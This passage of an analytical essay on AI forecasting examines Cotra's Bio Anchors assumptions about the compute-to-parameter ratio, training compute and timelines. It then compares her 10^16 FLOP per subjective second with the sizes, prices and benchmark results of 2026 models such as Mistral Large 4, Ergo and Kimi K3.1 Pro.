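The table gives the parameter count for several combinations of n (passes per subjective second) and q (FLOP per parameter per pass). The column for F = 10^15 leaves out Cotra's tenfold allowance for less efficient designs.

| n | q | r | P if F = 10^15 | P if F = 10^16 |
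|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10^16 | 10^17 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^15 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^15 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 5 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 5 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^13 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10^12 | 10^13 |

A dense language model uses about 2 FLOP per parameter per pass, so it would need about 16 passes per subjective second to reach Cotra's central r of 30, which is more than her upper limit of ten. At three passes, roughly the speed of human speech, the model would have 1.7 × 10^15 parameters, more than five times her figure, and at ten passes it would still have 5 × 10^14.

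q must be at least 3.2 to reach 3 × 10^14 without exceeding ten passes. With GPT-3's design, attention raises q that far only in texts of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-3 could handle only 2,048. So for the language models that existed when Cotra wrote, her ranges imply a somewhat larger network than the one she chose.

Two later developments move r in opposite directions. Reasoning tokens raise n, and the row with 100 passes shows how much smaller the network becomes. Mixture-of-experts designs lower q if we count all the parameters, including those not used in a given pass. Suppose a model makes 100 passes per subjective second and uses about 3% of its parameters in each pass, the same share as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With F at 10^16, it has 5 × 10^13 active parameters and 1.6 × 10^15 in total. The active count is about six times smaller than Cotra's number and the total is about five times larger,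 so the size of such a model depends on which parameters we count.

### Whether researchers would raise the ratio

Cotra's argument for 30 starts from a real incentive for developers to use fewer parameters. Under the rule she uses for training data, a network with a tenth of the parameters needs only about a sixth of the data. If it performs the same number of FLOP per subjective second and is just as capable, training it also takes about a sixth of the computation.

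However, developers already wanted a higher ratio of FLOP to parameters before 2020. The range of 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter comes from networks that people designed while paying for data and computation, so the range should already reflect any easy gains from raising the ratio. Cotra reasons this way when she doubts that researchers could soon build the compact network of the genome hypothesis. The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to raising the ratio from 10 to 30.

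The argument also assumes that a network would be equally capable with fewer parameters if it did the same amount of computation. The later experiments with looped and mixture-of-experts models mostly contradicted this. Counted over all parameters, q has fallen by a factor of more than 30, from about 2 in GPT-3 to about 0.06 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Cotra had thought a fall less likely than a rise.

She has been closer to right about n, the other factor in r. If GPT-5 uses 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work, and each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, r is between 56 and 560. That whole range is above 30, though probably not mainly because developers wanted to save training data. They let models write long reasoning because it produces better answers.

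Choosing 30 over 10 makes the network about three times smaller, which is a small change in a range that covers a factor of 10,000.

### How much uncertainty the ratio adds

Cotra says she shifted the distribution "for simplicity". The shift moves its centre but keeps its width, so her parameter count is exactly as uncertain as F. In effect she treats r as known, even though she has just given it a range of four orders of magnitude.

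We can estimate how much uncertainty this leaves out. Suppose that n and q are independent, and that each is log-uniform, meaning that every factor of ten within its range is equally likely. The standard deviation of a uniform distribution is its width divided by the square root of 12. Both ranges are two orders of magnitude wide, so each has a standard deviation of 2 ÷ 3.46, or 0.58 orders of magnitude. For independent quantities the squares of the standard deviations add up:

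standard deviation of r = √(0.58² + 0.58²) = 0.82 orders of magnitude

Dividing F by r combines the uncertainty in both. If F has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the parameter count has:

√(2² + 0.82²) = 2.16 orders of magnitude

The difference is small because the larger of two independent uncertainties accounts for most of the total. Including the uncertainty in r widens one standard deviation from a factor of 100 in each direction to a factor of about 145.

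The standard deviation of F in Cotra's model must be at least two orders of magnitude, because she added two when she moved from the brain to a transformative model. Another indication is that, for the genome hypothesis, she allows about three orders of magnitude on either side of the central parameter count, to match her uncertainty about how much larger or smaller than the brain a transformative model would be. This adjustment contributes 1.5 orders of magnitude if those limits mark two standard deviations, or three if they mark one, before adding the uncertainty about the brain. The table covers these possibilities.

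| Standard deviation of F | Standard deviation of P with uncertain r | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.71 | 14% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 8% |
| 3 | 3.11 | 4% |
| 4 | 4.08 | 2% |

Cotra's simplification therefore has little effect on the width, and this would be true even with much wider ranges. Extending n up to 300 and q down to 0.03, to cover the models of 2026, raises the standard deviation of r to 1.43. If the standard deviation of F is 2, that of the parameter count becomes 2.46.

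The assumption of independence matters little too. If n and q always rise and fall together, which is the worst case, the standard deviation of r is 1.15 and that of the parameter count is 2.31. More likely, they move in opposite directions, since a network that does little work per pass may need more passes, and this would make r less uncertain. r and F are also linked because the estimates of both depend on how often neurons fire, so an error in that rate partly cancels when we divide one by the other.

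The choice of r does change the centre of the distribution. The median is 10^15 parameters when r is 10 and 3 × 10^14 when r is 30. If n and q were independent and log-uniform, r would exceed 30 only about 28% of the time, so 30 is well above the middle of r's range but far from the top.

### From parameters to training compute

Cotra needs the parameter count to estimate how much computation it takes to train the model. Her formula is:

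training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience that count as one data point. A model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points. The exponent α determines how fast that number grows with P, and K scales it. Cotra uses distributions for both, but in a worked example she takes K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With this exponent, doubling the parameters multiplies the data needed by 1.74, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 6.3.

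The worked example is about a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. People typically need several hours of play to learn a game well, and Cotra assumes an effective horizon of one hour, so H is 3,600 subjective seconds. She assumes that the model must be larger than a bee's brain but may be smaller than a mouse's, and settles on at least 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. The calculation is then:

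data points = 1,700 × (3 × 10^9)^0.8 = 6.5 × 10^10

training FLOP = 10^11 × 3,600 × 6.5 × 10^10 = 2.3 × 10^25

At Cotra's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this would cost roughly $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on a skill with little commercial value.

The printed version of this calculation gives 10^11 where the parameter count belongs. The error is only in the text, because her result of 2 × 10^25 is correct for 3 × 10^9 parameters. Using 10^11 would have given 4 × 10^26. Confusing FLOP per subjective second with parameters therefore makes the training estimate about 17 times too high when r is about 33.

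For the transformative model, the same formula with P = 3.2 × 10^14 gives about 7 × 10^14 data points. The table shows this number multiplied by F and by the median horizon of each neural network hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Median H | Formula with single values | Cotra's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 2 × 10^32 | 10^31 |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10^35 | 3 × 10^34 |
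| Long horizon | 1 year | 2 × 10^38 | 10^38 |

The two columns differ by a factor of between 2 and 20. Cotra worked with whole distributions for F, H, K and α, and the median of such a calculation need not equal the result of putting one typical value into each place. The formula is more useful for ratios, that is, for working out how much the answer changes when one input changes. Because P equals F / r, it can be rewritten as:

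training FLOP = H × K × F^(1+α) × r^(−α)

F enters the calculation twice, through the computation for each subjective second of training and through the amount of data, while the ratio r enters only through the amount of data.

| Change | Effect on training FLOP if α = 0.8 | If α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| F ten times higher | 63 times more | 100 times more |
| r ten times higher | 6.3 times less | 10 times less |

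Cotra's rule of thumb is that each order of magnitude in F adds about two orders of magnitude to training compute, which slightly rounds up the figure her exponent gives.

The same exponents show how much each input contributes to the uncertainty about training. If F has a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, it contributes 1.8 × 2 = 3.6. The three neural network hypotheses together cover horizons from one subjective second to 10^9, and treating H as log-uniform over that range gives it a standard deviation of 2.6. r contributes 0.8 × 0.82, or 0.65. Added in quadrature, the three give 4.49 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.44 if r were known exactly.

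Cotra named the horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty. By this calculation, F contributes more unless F's standard deviation is below about 1.4. She may have had in mind that researchers disagree more about horizons, or that she had less evidence about them. r contributes far less than either. Cotra told Filan that her estimates of training computation span about 22 orders of magnitude, and moving r across its full range with everything else fixed changes the estimate by 3.2 orders of magnitude.

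The formula has weaknesses that no choice of r can fix. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* tentatively concludes that forecasters cannot use horizon lengths in practice to estimate the cost of training a transformative model. A task's horizon is hard to measure accurately, and developers can save computation with methods such as curriculum learning, in which a model practises on easier material first. The article describes its evidence as weak.

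The formula also covers only the model's own computation. A model that learns by acting needs a simulated world to act in, and running that simulation takes computation too. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether this can be ignored, mainly for the evolution hypothesis. In a passage quoted in the discussion, Cotra acknowledges that she left it out. Text and images need almost no simulation, and she thought that game-playing agents and the games they play used similar amounts of computation. If that stayed true, including the environment would double the total, which is much less than the effect of a tenfold error in r. A detailed physical world full of other creatures could add more computation than that.

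### Converting the errors into years

In Cotra's forecast, an error in training compute changes the year in which a developer can afford to train the model. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her assumptions imply that effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year. A tenfold increase takes 1.8 years at that rate and 1.0 year at the actual rate of 10.7-fold a year.

| Change | α | Years at 3.6-fold growth | Years at 10.7-fold growth |
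|---|---|---|---|
| F ten times higher | 0.8 | 3.2 later | 1.7 later |
| F ten times higher | 1 | 3.6 later | 1.9 later |
| r ten times higher | 0.8 | 1.4 earlier | 0.8 earlier |
| r ten times higher | 1 | 1.8 earlier | 1.0 earlier |

If Cotra had used the midpoint of 10 for r, training would have taken about 2.5 times as much computation with her exponent, and the date when it becomes affordable would have been about nine months later at the slower rate and five months later at the faster one. With r at 0.1, the bottom of her range, the delay would be 3.6 years at the slower rate and 1.9 at the faster. With r at 1,000, the top of her range, the date would come 2.2 or 1.2 years sooner. Changing the size of the network by a factor of 10,000 therefore moves the date by less than six years.

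The rate of 3.6 may be too high for Cotra's assumptions about later years. The retrospective also gives 3.6 as the growth Epoch AI measured in computation, before counting better algorithms, so the match could be a coincidence or a slip. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a visual summary of her report, Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending doubles every two years and the price of computation halves about every two and a half. She also assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years. Multiplied together, these trends give growth of about 2.5-fold per year.

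At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, and the whole range of r corresponds to about eight years. The same range would correspond to more years in the later decades of the forecast, when growth slows. Cotra expected the price of computation to level off after falling by six orders of magnitude, and she capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

These delays apply to the neural network hypotheses, to which Cotra gives 65% of the weight. The lifetime, evolution and genome hypotheses do not use r, so her combined forecast would be delayed by less.

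### The exponent after 2022

By 2022 Cotra had shortened her timelines, and the retrospective gives her new date as 2040. In her update that year, she considered the Chinchilla result from Hoffmann and colleagues, among other findings. In her original report, data grew as the 0.8th power of the parameter count, largely because of earlier scaling laws from Kaplan and colleagues. The Chinchilla experiments indicated that data and parameters should grow in proportion, which makes the exponent α equal to 1.

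This revision doesn't change F, r or the 3 × 10^14 parameters, because α enters the calculation only after the parameter count is known. It does increase the data needed to train a network of that size. K has to change together with α, since the two describe the same existing networks, so this comparison assumes that both versions of the rule give the same data requirement for a network of GPT-3's size. Cotra's central network has about 1,800 times as many parameters as GPT-3. It needs about 400 times as much data if α is 0.8, and 1,800 times as much if α is 1. That 4.5-fold difference corresponds to about 14 months at 3.6-fold growth per year.

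A higher α alone should have made her forecast later. It became earlier, so her other reasons for changing it must have outweighed this one.

A higher α also strengthens the argument for raising r, because each parameter saved then saves more data. With α at 1, training compute is proportional to F² ÷ r, so for the same F, a network with a third of the parameters needs a third of the training compute. This still holds only if the smaller network is equally capable.

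### Setting the parameter count by the genome

The genome hypothesis does not use r. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four values and so holds two bits. That makes 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, and Cotra assumes one parameter per byte. The reasoning is that evolution searched through compact genomes that contain instructions for growing a large brain, rather than through all possible large brains, and that human designers might manage something similar.

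The model still performs 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, so each parameter has to account for far more of them:

r = 10^16 ÷ (7.5 × 10^8) = 1.3 × 10^7

This is about 420,000 times Cotra's usual ratio. With α at 0.8, the smaller parameter count alone reduces the training data by a factor of about 32,000. The genome hypothesis partly offsets this reduction by assuming a longer typical horizon, about five subjective years compared with one in the long-horizon neural network hypothesis.

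Because the parameter count no longer depends on F, the result is less sensitive to errors in F. A tenfold increase in F now multiplies training compute by 10, instead of 63. If F has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, it contributes two orders of magnitude to the uncertainty about training compute, down from 3.6. Cotra's distribution for this hypothesis is also narrower. She attributes this mainly to starting with a single figure for the genome's size, whereas she had a wide distribution for the brain's FLOP/s. The exponent matters less too, because 7.5 × 10^8 parameters is within the range of networks that people had already trained, so no long extrapolation is needed.

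Cotra distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis. On the first, researchers would build a model with only this many parameters. She was very sceptical of this, since they would have to work out how the genome directs the growth of a brain or invent something equally good, and even then ordinary training methods might fail to find the right settings. She found the second reading more convincing. On that reading, the model is an ordinary large network, and the size of the genome indicates only how many of its training examples need a long horizon. This doesn't change the conversion from F to parameters, so the network could still have 3 × 10^14 of them.

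Her evidence against both readings comes from the video game example. Mice and humans have genomes of nearly the same size. If the cost of learning to learn depended on the genome, a model that picks up new games should need about one hour-long data point for each of 7.5 × 10^8 parameters:

10^11 × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10^8 = 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP

That would have cost between $2 million and $3 million, which several companies could easily have afforded in 2020. No such model existed, despite various attempts, and Cotra counted this as substantial evidence against the hypothesis. The possibility that researchers didn't know how to set up the training weakens this evidence. Cotra found that possibility somewhat plausible, so she still gave the hypothesis a weight of 10%.

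### What made the forecast late

No value of r in Cotra's range would have corrected her forecast, which was some twenty years too late. At growth of 3.6-fold a year, the available computation increases by a factor of about 10^11 in twenty years. Raising r from 30 to 1,000, the top of her range, would have reduced the requirement by a factor of only 16. To correct the forecast by changing F alone, she would have needed a starting value of about 10^10 FLOP per subjective second, a millionth of the one she used.

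The retrospective attributes the error mainly to the estimate of algorithmic progress. It draws on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's data with Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast spending would rise and prices would fall. They left out that developers also train for longer, which made a smaller difference. With Epoch AI's numbers in place of the original ones, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030.

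Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one 2020 paper, by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved about every 16 months. That is an improvement of nearly 70% a year. Cotra lowered it to about 30%, reasoning that researchers can improve a narrow, well-defined benchmark faster than general ability. The actual rate was around 200%, so even the unadjusted figure would have been much too low. According to the retrospective, this was because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while progress at the frontier was faster. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model.

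The choice among horizon lengths matters surprisingly little. According to the retrospective, the highest and lowest hypotheses roughly cancel out, and keeping only the hypothesis with a brain-sized model and a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had criticised the model for treating important variables, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, as fixed numbers instead of distributions. The retrospective suggests that a formal analysis with distributions might have exposed the problem. Cotra also treated r as a fixed number, but an error in r doesn't compound over time as an error in a growth rate does. Over ten years, a 30% annual improvement reduces the computation needed about 14-fold, while a 200% annual improvement reduces it about 59,000-fold, more than 4,000 times as much. A tenfold error in r changes the training requirement by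 a factor of about six in any year of the forecast.

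## What a subjective second costs to run

By current standards, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second is not much arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, and a well-written program might reach 40% of that. To run at human speed, the transformative model would need:

10^16 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 25 chips

The chips also have to store the model. At one byte per parameter, 3 × 10^14 parameters take up 300 terabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

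300,000 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 3,750 chips

Memory therefore determines the smallest machine that can run the model. One copy at human speed would use less than 1% of the arithmetic these chips could do.

Operators can avoid most of this waste by running many copies at once, because the copies share the same stored parameters. The 3,750 chips can do enough arithmetic for 150 copies at human speed, or one copy per 25 chips.

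In practice the operator would need more copies than that to use the chips fully, because each copy also needs memory for the keys and values of its own text. Suppose this takes one terabyte per copy. Every 25 chips have two terabytes of memory, which leaves one terabyte for parameters. Fitting the whole model then takes 7,500 chips, enough for 300 copies. Each copy still uses 25 chips, but the operator has to find work for twice as many copies.

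NVIDIA's newer B300 performs roughly 2.5 times as many 16-bit FLOP/s as the H100 and has 288 gigabytes of memory.

| | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful FLOP/s, at 40% of peak | 4 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Chips needed for the arithmetic | 25 | 10 |
| Chips needed to store the parameters | 3,750 | 1,042 |
| Copies needed to use all the arithmetic | 150 | 104 |

Storing each parameter in four bits would halve the number of B300s needed for memory, to 521. But both chips work faster on numbers with fewer bits, so the arithmetic would need fewer chips too.

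The same imbalance exists in much smaller models. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* gives the download size at three levels of precision, and Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* gives the minimum number of NVIDIA chips for each.

| Bits per parameter | Size of the download | Minimum chips |
|---|---|---|
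| 4 | 626 gigabytes | 4 |
| 8 | 1.17 terabytes | 8 |
| 16 | 2.22 terabytes | 16 |

Ergo performs about 1.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token. On Amazon's own chips it generates a little over 400 tokens per second, which takes about 4.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or a ninth of what one H100 can usefully do. It still needs several chips because it doesn't fit in the memory of one.

### The price of a subjective hour

A subjective hour takes 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP at Cotra's figure. Chip rents vary by provider and contract length, so the table uses round figures of $2 an hour for an H100 and $5 for a B300. The price of a subjective hour is proportional to the rent.

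| Basis | Price per subjective hour |
|---|---|
| 25 H100s, with the machine fully shared | $50 |
| 10 B300s, with the machine fully shared | $50 |
| 3,750 H100s running a single copy | $7,500 |
| 1,042 B300s running a single copy | $5,200 |
| Cotra's 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar | $360 |

Cotra's "virtual human" had to be about as cheap as a human worker. At $50 an hour, it could compete with many skilled workers in rich countries, but at $7,500 an hour it could compete with almost no one. The model would therefore make economic sense only if an operator had work for a hundred or more copies at the same time.

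We can check these prices against what companies charge for existing models. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, costs $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens. It has 52 billion active parameters (Mistral, 2026). At the usual two FLOP per active parameter per token, processing a million tokens takes about 10^17 FLOP, so Cotra's subjective hour takes as much computation as processing 346 million tokens. That would cost about $240 at the input price and $730 at the output price.

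Both are well above $50. Generating text uses the chips' arithmetic capacity inefficiently, and the price also has to cover idle machines and any profit. Companies also have some freedom in what they charge. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters but costs $2 and $10. Moonshot made attention more efficient in the newer model, but that may not explain the whole price difference.

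### What the models of 2026 use

The few leading models with published sizes include Mistral Large 4, Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* gives the sizes of Ergo, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

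| | Mistral Large 4 | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 52 billion | 55 billion | 104 billion |
| Total parameters | 1.05 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| FLOP per token | 1.0 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^11 |
| F at 5 tokens per subjective second | 5.2 × 10^11 | 5.5 × 10^11 | 1.0 × 10^12 |
| F at 100 tokens | 1.0 × 10^13 | 1.1 × 10^13 | 2.1 × 10^13 |
| F at 1,000 tokens | 1.0 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^14 |

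*Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reported 49 billion active parameters for Mistral Large 4 when the preview came out in early October. The difference hardly affects the results. The FLOP figures leave out attention, which adds to the total in long texts.

At five tokens per subjective second, roughly the speed of reading, Mistral Large 4 uses about 20,000 times less compute than Cotra's 10^16 operations. At 1,000 tokens, far more than most estimates for current agents, it still uses about 100 times less. To reach 10^16, it would need to process 96,000 tokens for every second of human work.

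How surprising this is depends on the number of tokens per subjective second. The standard deviation of F in Cotra's model is at least two orders of magnitude. If it is exactly two, the result for 1,000 tokens is one standard deviation below her median, which is unremarkable, and the result for five tokens is more than two below. A rate of 100 is probably the most realistic for software work, since it is within the range estimated for GPT-5. At that rate, Mistral Large 4 uses about 10^13 FLOP per subjective second, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain.

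Amazon's published costs allow a check that doesn't require choosing a number of tokens. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo on software tasks from its own businesses and reports an average cost of $1.41 per task. At Ergo's listed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens, $1.41 pays for at most 1.41 million newly processed tokens. Processing them takes about 1.6 × 10^17 FLOP, which Cotra's model would use in 16 subjective seconds. If Amazon calculated the cost from its listed prices, Ergo would use as much computation per subjective second as Cotra's model only if a person could do the average task in 16 seconds, and software tasks usually take far longer.

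Running costs are correspondingly low. At 100 output tokens per subjective second, a subjective hour takes 360,000 tokens, which cost $0.76 with Mistral Large 4 and $3.60 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Agents also use input tokens, which add to the cost. With the token mix of the coding agents described earlier, and Mistral's price of $0.07 per million tokens for input the model has already processed, the total for Mistral Large 4 is about 4.3 times the cost of the output alone, or $3.30 per subjective hour.

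Even a fast model may not work faster than a person if it needs many tokens for each subjective second. At 400 tokens per second, Ergo runs 80 subjective seconds per second of clock time if each takes five tokens, but only 0.4 if each takes 1,000. Amazon also offers a limited preview that adds a chip with faster memory and reaches 2,200 tokens per second, which would raise the 0.4 to 2.2.

### Progress since 2020

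Cotra's 10^16 was meant for the methods of 2020, so part of the gap may simply reflect better methods. In her formula with α = 0.8, training compute is proportional to F^1.8 when r and the horizon stay fixed. Algorithmic progress of 200% a year, the rate in the retrospective on her forecast, reduces the training requirement 729-fold in six years. If all of this came from models that need fewer FLOP per subjective second, then F would have fallen by:

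729^(1/1.8) = about 39

This would lower the estimate from 10^16 to about 2.6 × 10^14. At 100 tokens per subjective second, the three models would then be 12 to 25 times below it, instead of 480 to 960 times.

A factor of 39 is probably too high, because some of the progress came from better data and training methods that leave F unchanged. Developers do report rapid gains, though. Moonshot AI claims that the design of Kimi K3 improved "scaling efficiency" about 2.5 times over Kimi K2, its model from July 2025. Amazon estimates that Ergo has 19.6 times the compute efficiency of the basic version of Kimi K2 on computer code it had not trained on. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and neither directly measures how much less computation a model needs to do a given job.

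### Whether the brain is larger than a machine needs to be

Another explanation for the gap is that human-level work requires less computation than the brain's size suggests. One argument for this draws on a 2022 finding by Hoffmann and colleagues that, for a given amount of training computation, the best language model has about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, did better than Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation on less text.

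A smaller AI model can be trained on more data to make up for its size, but this is harder for a brain. Doubling the data a person learns from would mean doubling their lifespan or the rate at which they take in information, and both are very hard for evolution to change. Growing a larger brain may have been the easier way to make people more capable. If so, the brain is larger than the best size for a learner with plenty of data.

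Language models train on far more text than any person reads. Someone who read four words per second, day and night, for 30 years would get through about five billion tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports training on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 3,100 times as many, or 484 for each of the model's 32 billion active parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that shows how parameters and data can replace each other. With P parameters and D tokens of training data, the error in predicting text is:

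error = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For a network with 3 × 10^14 parameters trained on five billion tokens, the parameter term is only 0.005 and the data term is 0.79, so almost all of the avoidable error comes from having too little data. With Kimi K2's 15.5 trillion tokens, the data term falls to 0.08, and a network of about 130 million parameters, more than two million times smaller, would predict text as well as the larger network does with five billion.

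The calculation shows why abundant data could make a brain-sized network unnecessary, but we shouldn't take the factor of two million literally. The formula comes from networks with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters. It also describes people badly, since they reason and write much better than any 130-million-parameter model despite having seen far fewer words. People evidently learn more from each word than these networks do, and a larger brain may be part of the reason.

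Whether people have so little data is also debatable. At 10^6 bits per second, the lower estimate for signals leaving the retina, a person receives about 10^15 bits in 30 years. A token from a vocabulary of 160,000, like the one Kimi K3 uses, carries at most about 17 bits, so Kimi K2's training text contains no more than 2.7 × 10^14 bits. By this measure, a person has about four times as much data as Kimi K2. But one moment of vision is usually very similar to the next, while text condenses what many people have learned. A bit of text is therefore probably more useful for office work than a bit from the eye.

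Evolution can't have given the brain much of its knowledge before birth, because the genome holds at most 6 × 10^9 bits, far less than one bit per synapse. The genome could still contain good instructions for how to learn, which might help explain why people need so few words.

Abundant data helps only with work for which the data exists. A new employee learns a company's habits from a few weeks of experience, but no one can collect trillions of tokens about those habits. If larger networks learn more from each example, a small model trained on huge amounts of text could match people at common tasks but do worse than them at unfamiliar ones.

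### What the models still cannot do

Cotra's figure is for a transformative model, meaning one that would make the world economy grow ten times faster. Current models can't yet do everything such a model would have to do, so they may use much less than 10^16.

Amazon's tests of its own and other companies' models provide some evidence. The first and last rows of the table use public tests, and the other two use tasks that Amazon kept out of Ergo's training data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are closed models, which means outsiders cannot download their parameters. All scores are percentages.

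| Test | Mistral Large 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software tasks | 59.1 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Amazon's software tasks | 39.4 | 58.6 | 65.4 | 80.8 | 85.3 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 7.5 | 13.1 | 20.5 | 44.9 | 60.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 3.1 | 35.7 | 21.3 | 67.9 | 61.2 |

Amazon chose the private tasks, and they may favour Ergo over other open-weight models, but that would not explain why the closed models did so much better than Ergo. Amazon's results for its competitors agree only partly with the figures those companies published. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Amazon measured 63.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, close to the 65.7% Moonshot AI reported. But it measured only 30.1% for Mistral Large 4, against the 41% Mistral published, so the table may understate what that model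 can do.

The three models with published sizes can do much ordinary programming with hundreds of times less computation than Cotra's budget, so 10^16 FLOP per subjective second is clearly too high for that kind of work. But they fail most of the very long tasks, which are closer to what a transformative model would have to do. People also still notice a difference in quality. In blind code comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred Mistral Large 4's answer to Claude Opus 5.5's on only 22% of prompts.

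These weaknesses don't necessarily mean that the models need more computation per subjective second. Moonshot AI made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, without making it larger. Moonshot reported a score of 41.0% for Kimi K3 on APEX-Agents, a test of professional work, and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives 69.4% for K3.1 Pro. Some of the rise could come from changes in how the companies ran the test. Mistral reports that three more weeks of training raised Mistral Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%, while the model wrote 30% fewer output tokens. Its F on those tasks probably fell as it became more capable.

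The brain figure also covers sight, hearing and movement, while Ergo handles only text. This difference explains less of the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which accepts images and video. In Moonshot's tests, it scored 79.6% on OSWorld, which involves operating a computer through its screen, compared with 81.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. None of these models has to control a body, but Cotra's "virtual human" works remotely and wouldn't have to either. If remote work needed only a tenth of the brain's computation, the appropriate value of F would be 10^15, and the gap would be ten times smaller.

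The closed models do best on long tasks, so they would be the most useful for testing Cotra's number, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their sizes. A closed model with a trillion active parameters, about ten times as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would perform 2 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Its compute per subjective second would be 50 times below Cotra's 10^16 at 100 tokens per subjective second, and five times below at 1,000. If the closed models do better on long tasks because they are this large, Cotra's figure may not be far too high for such work. If they do better because of training, as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 did, then 10^16 is probably more than a transformative model needs.
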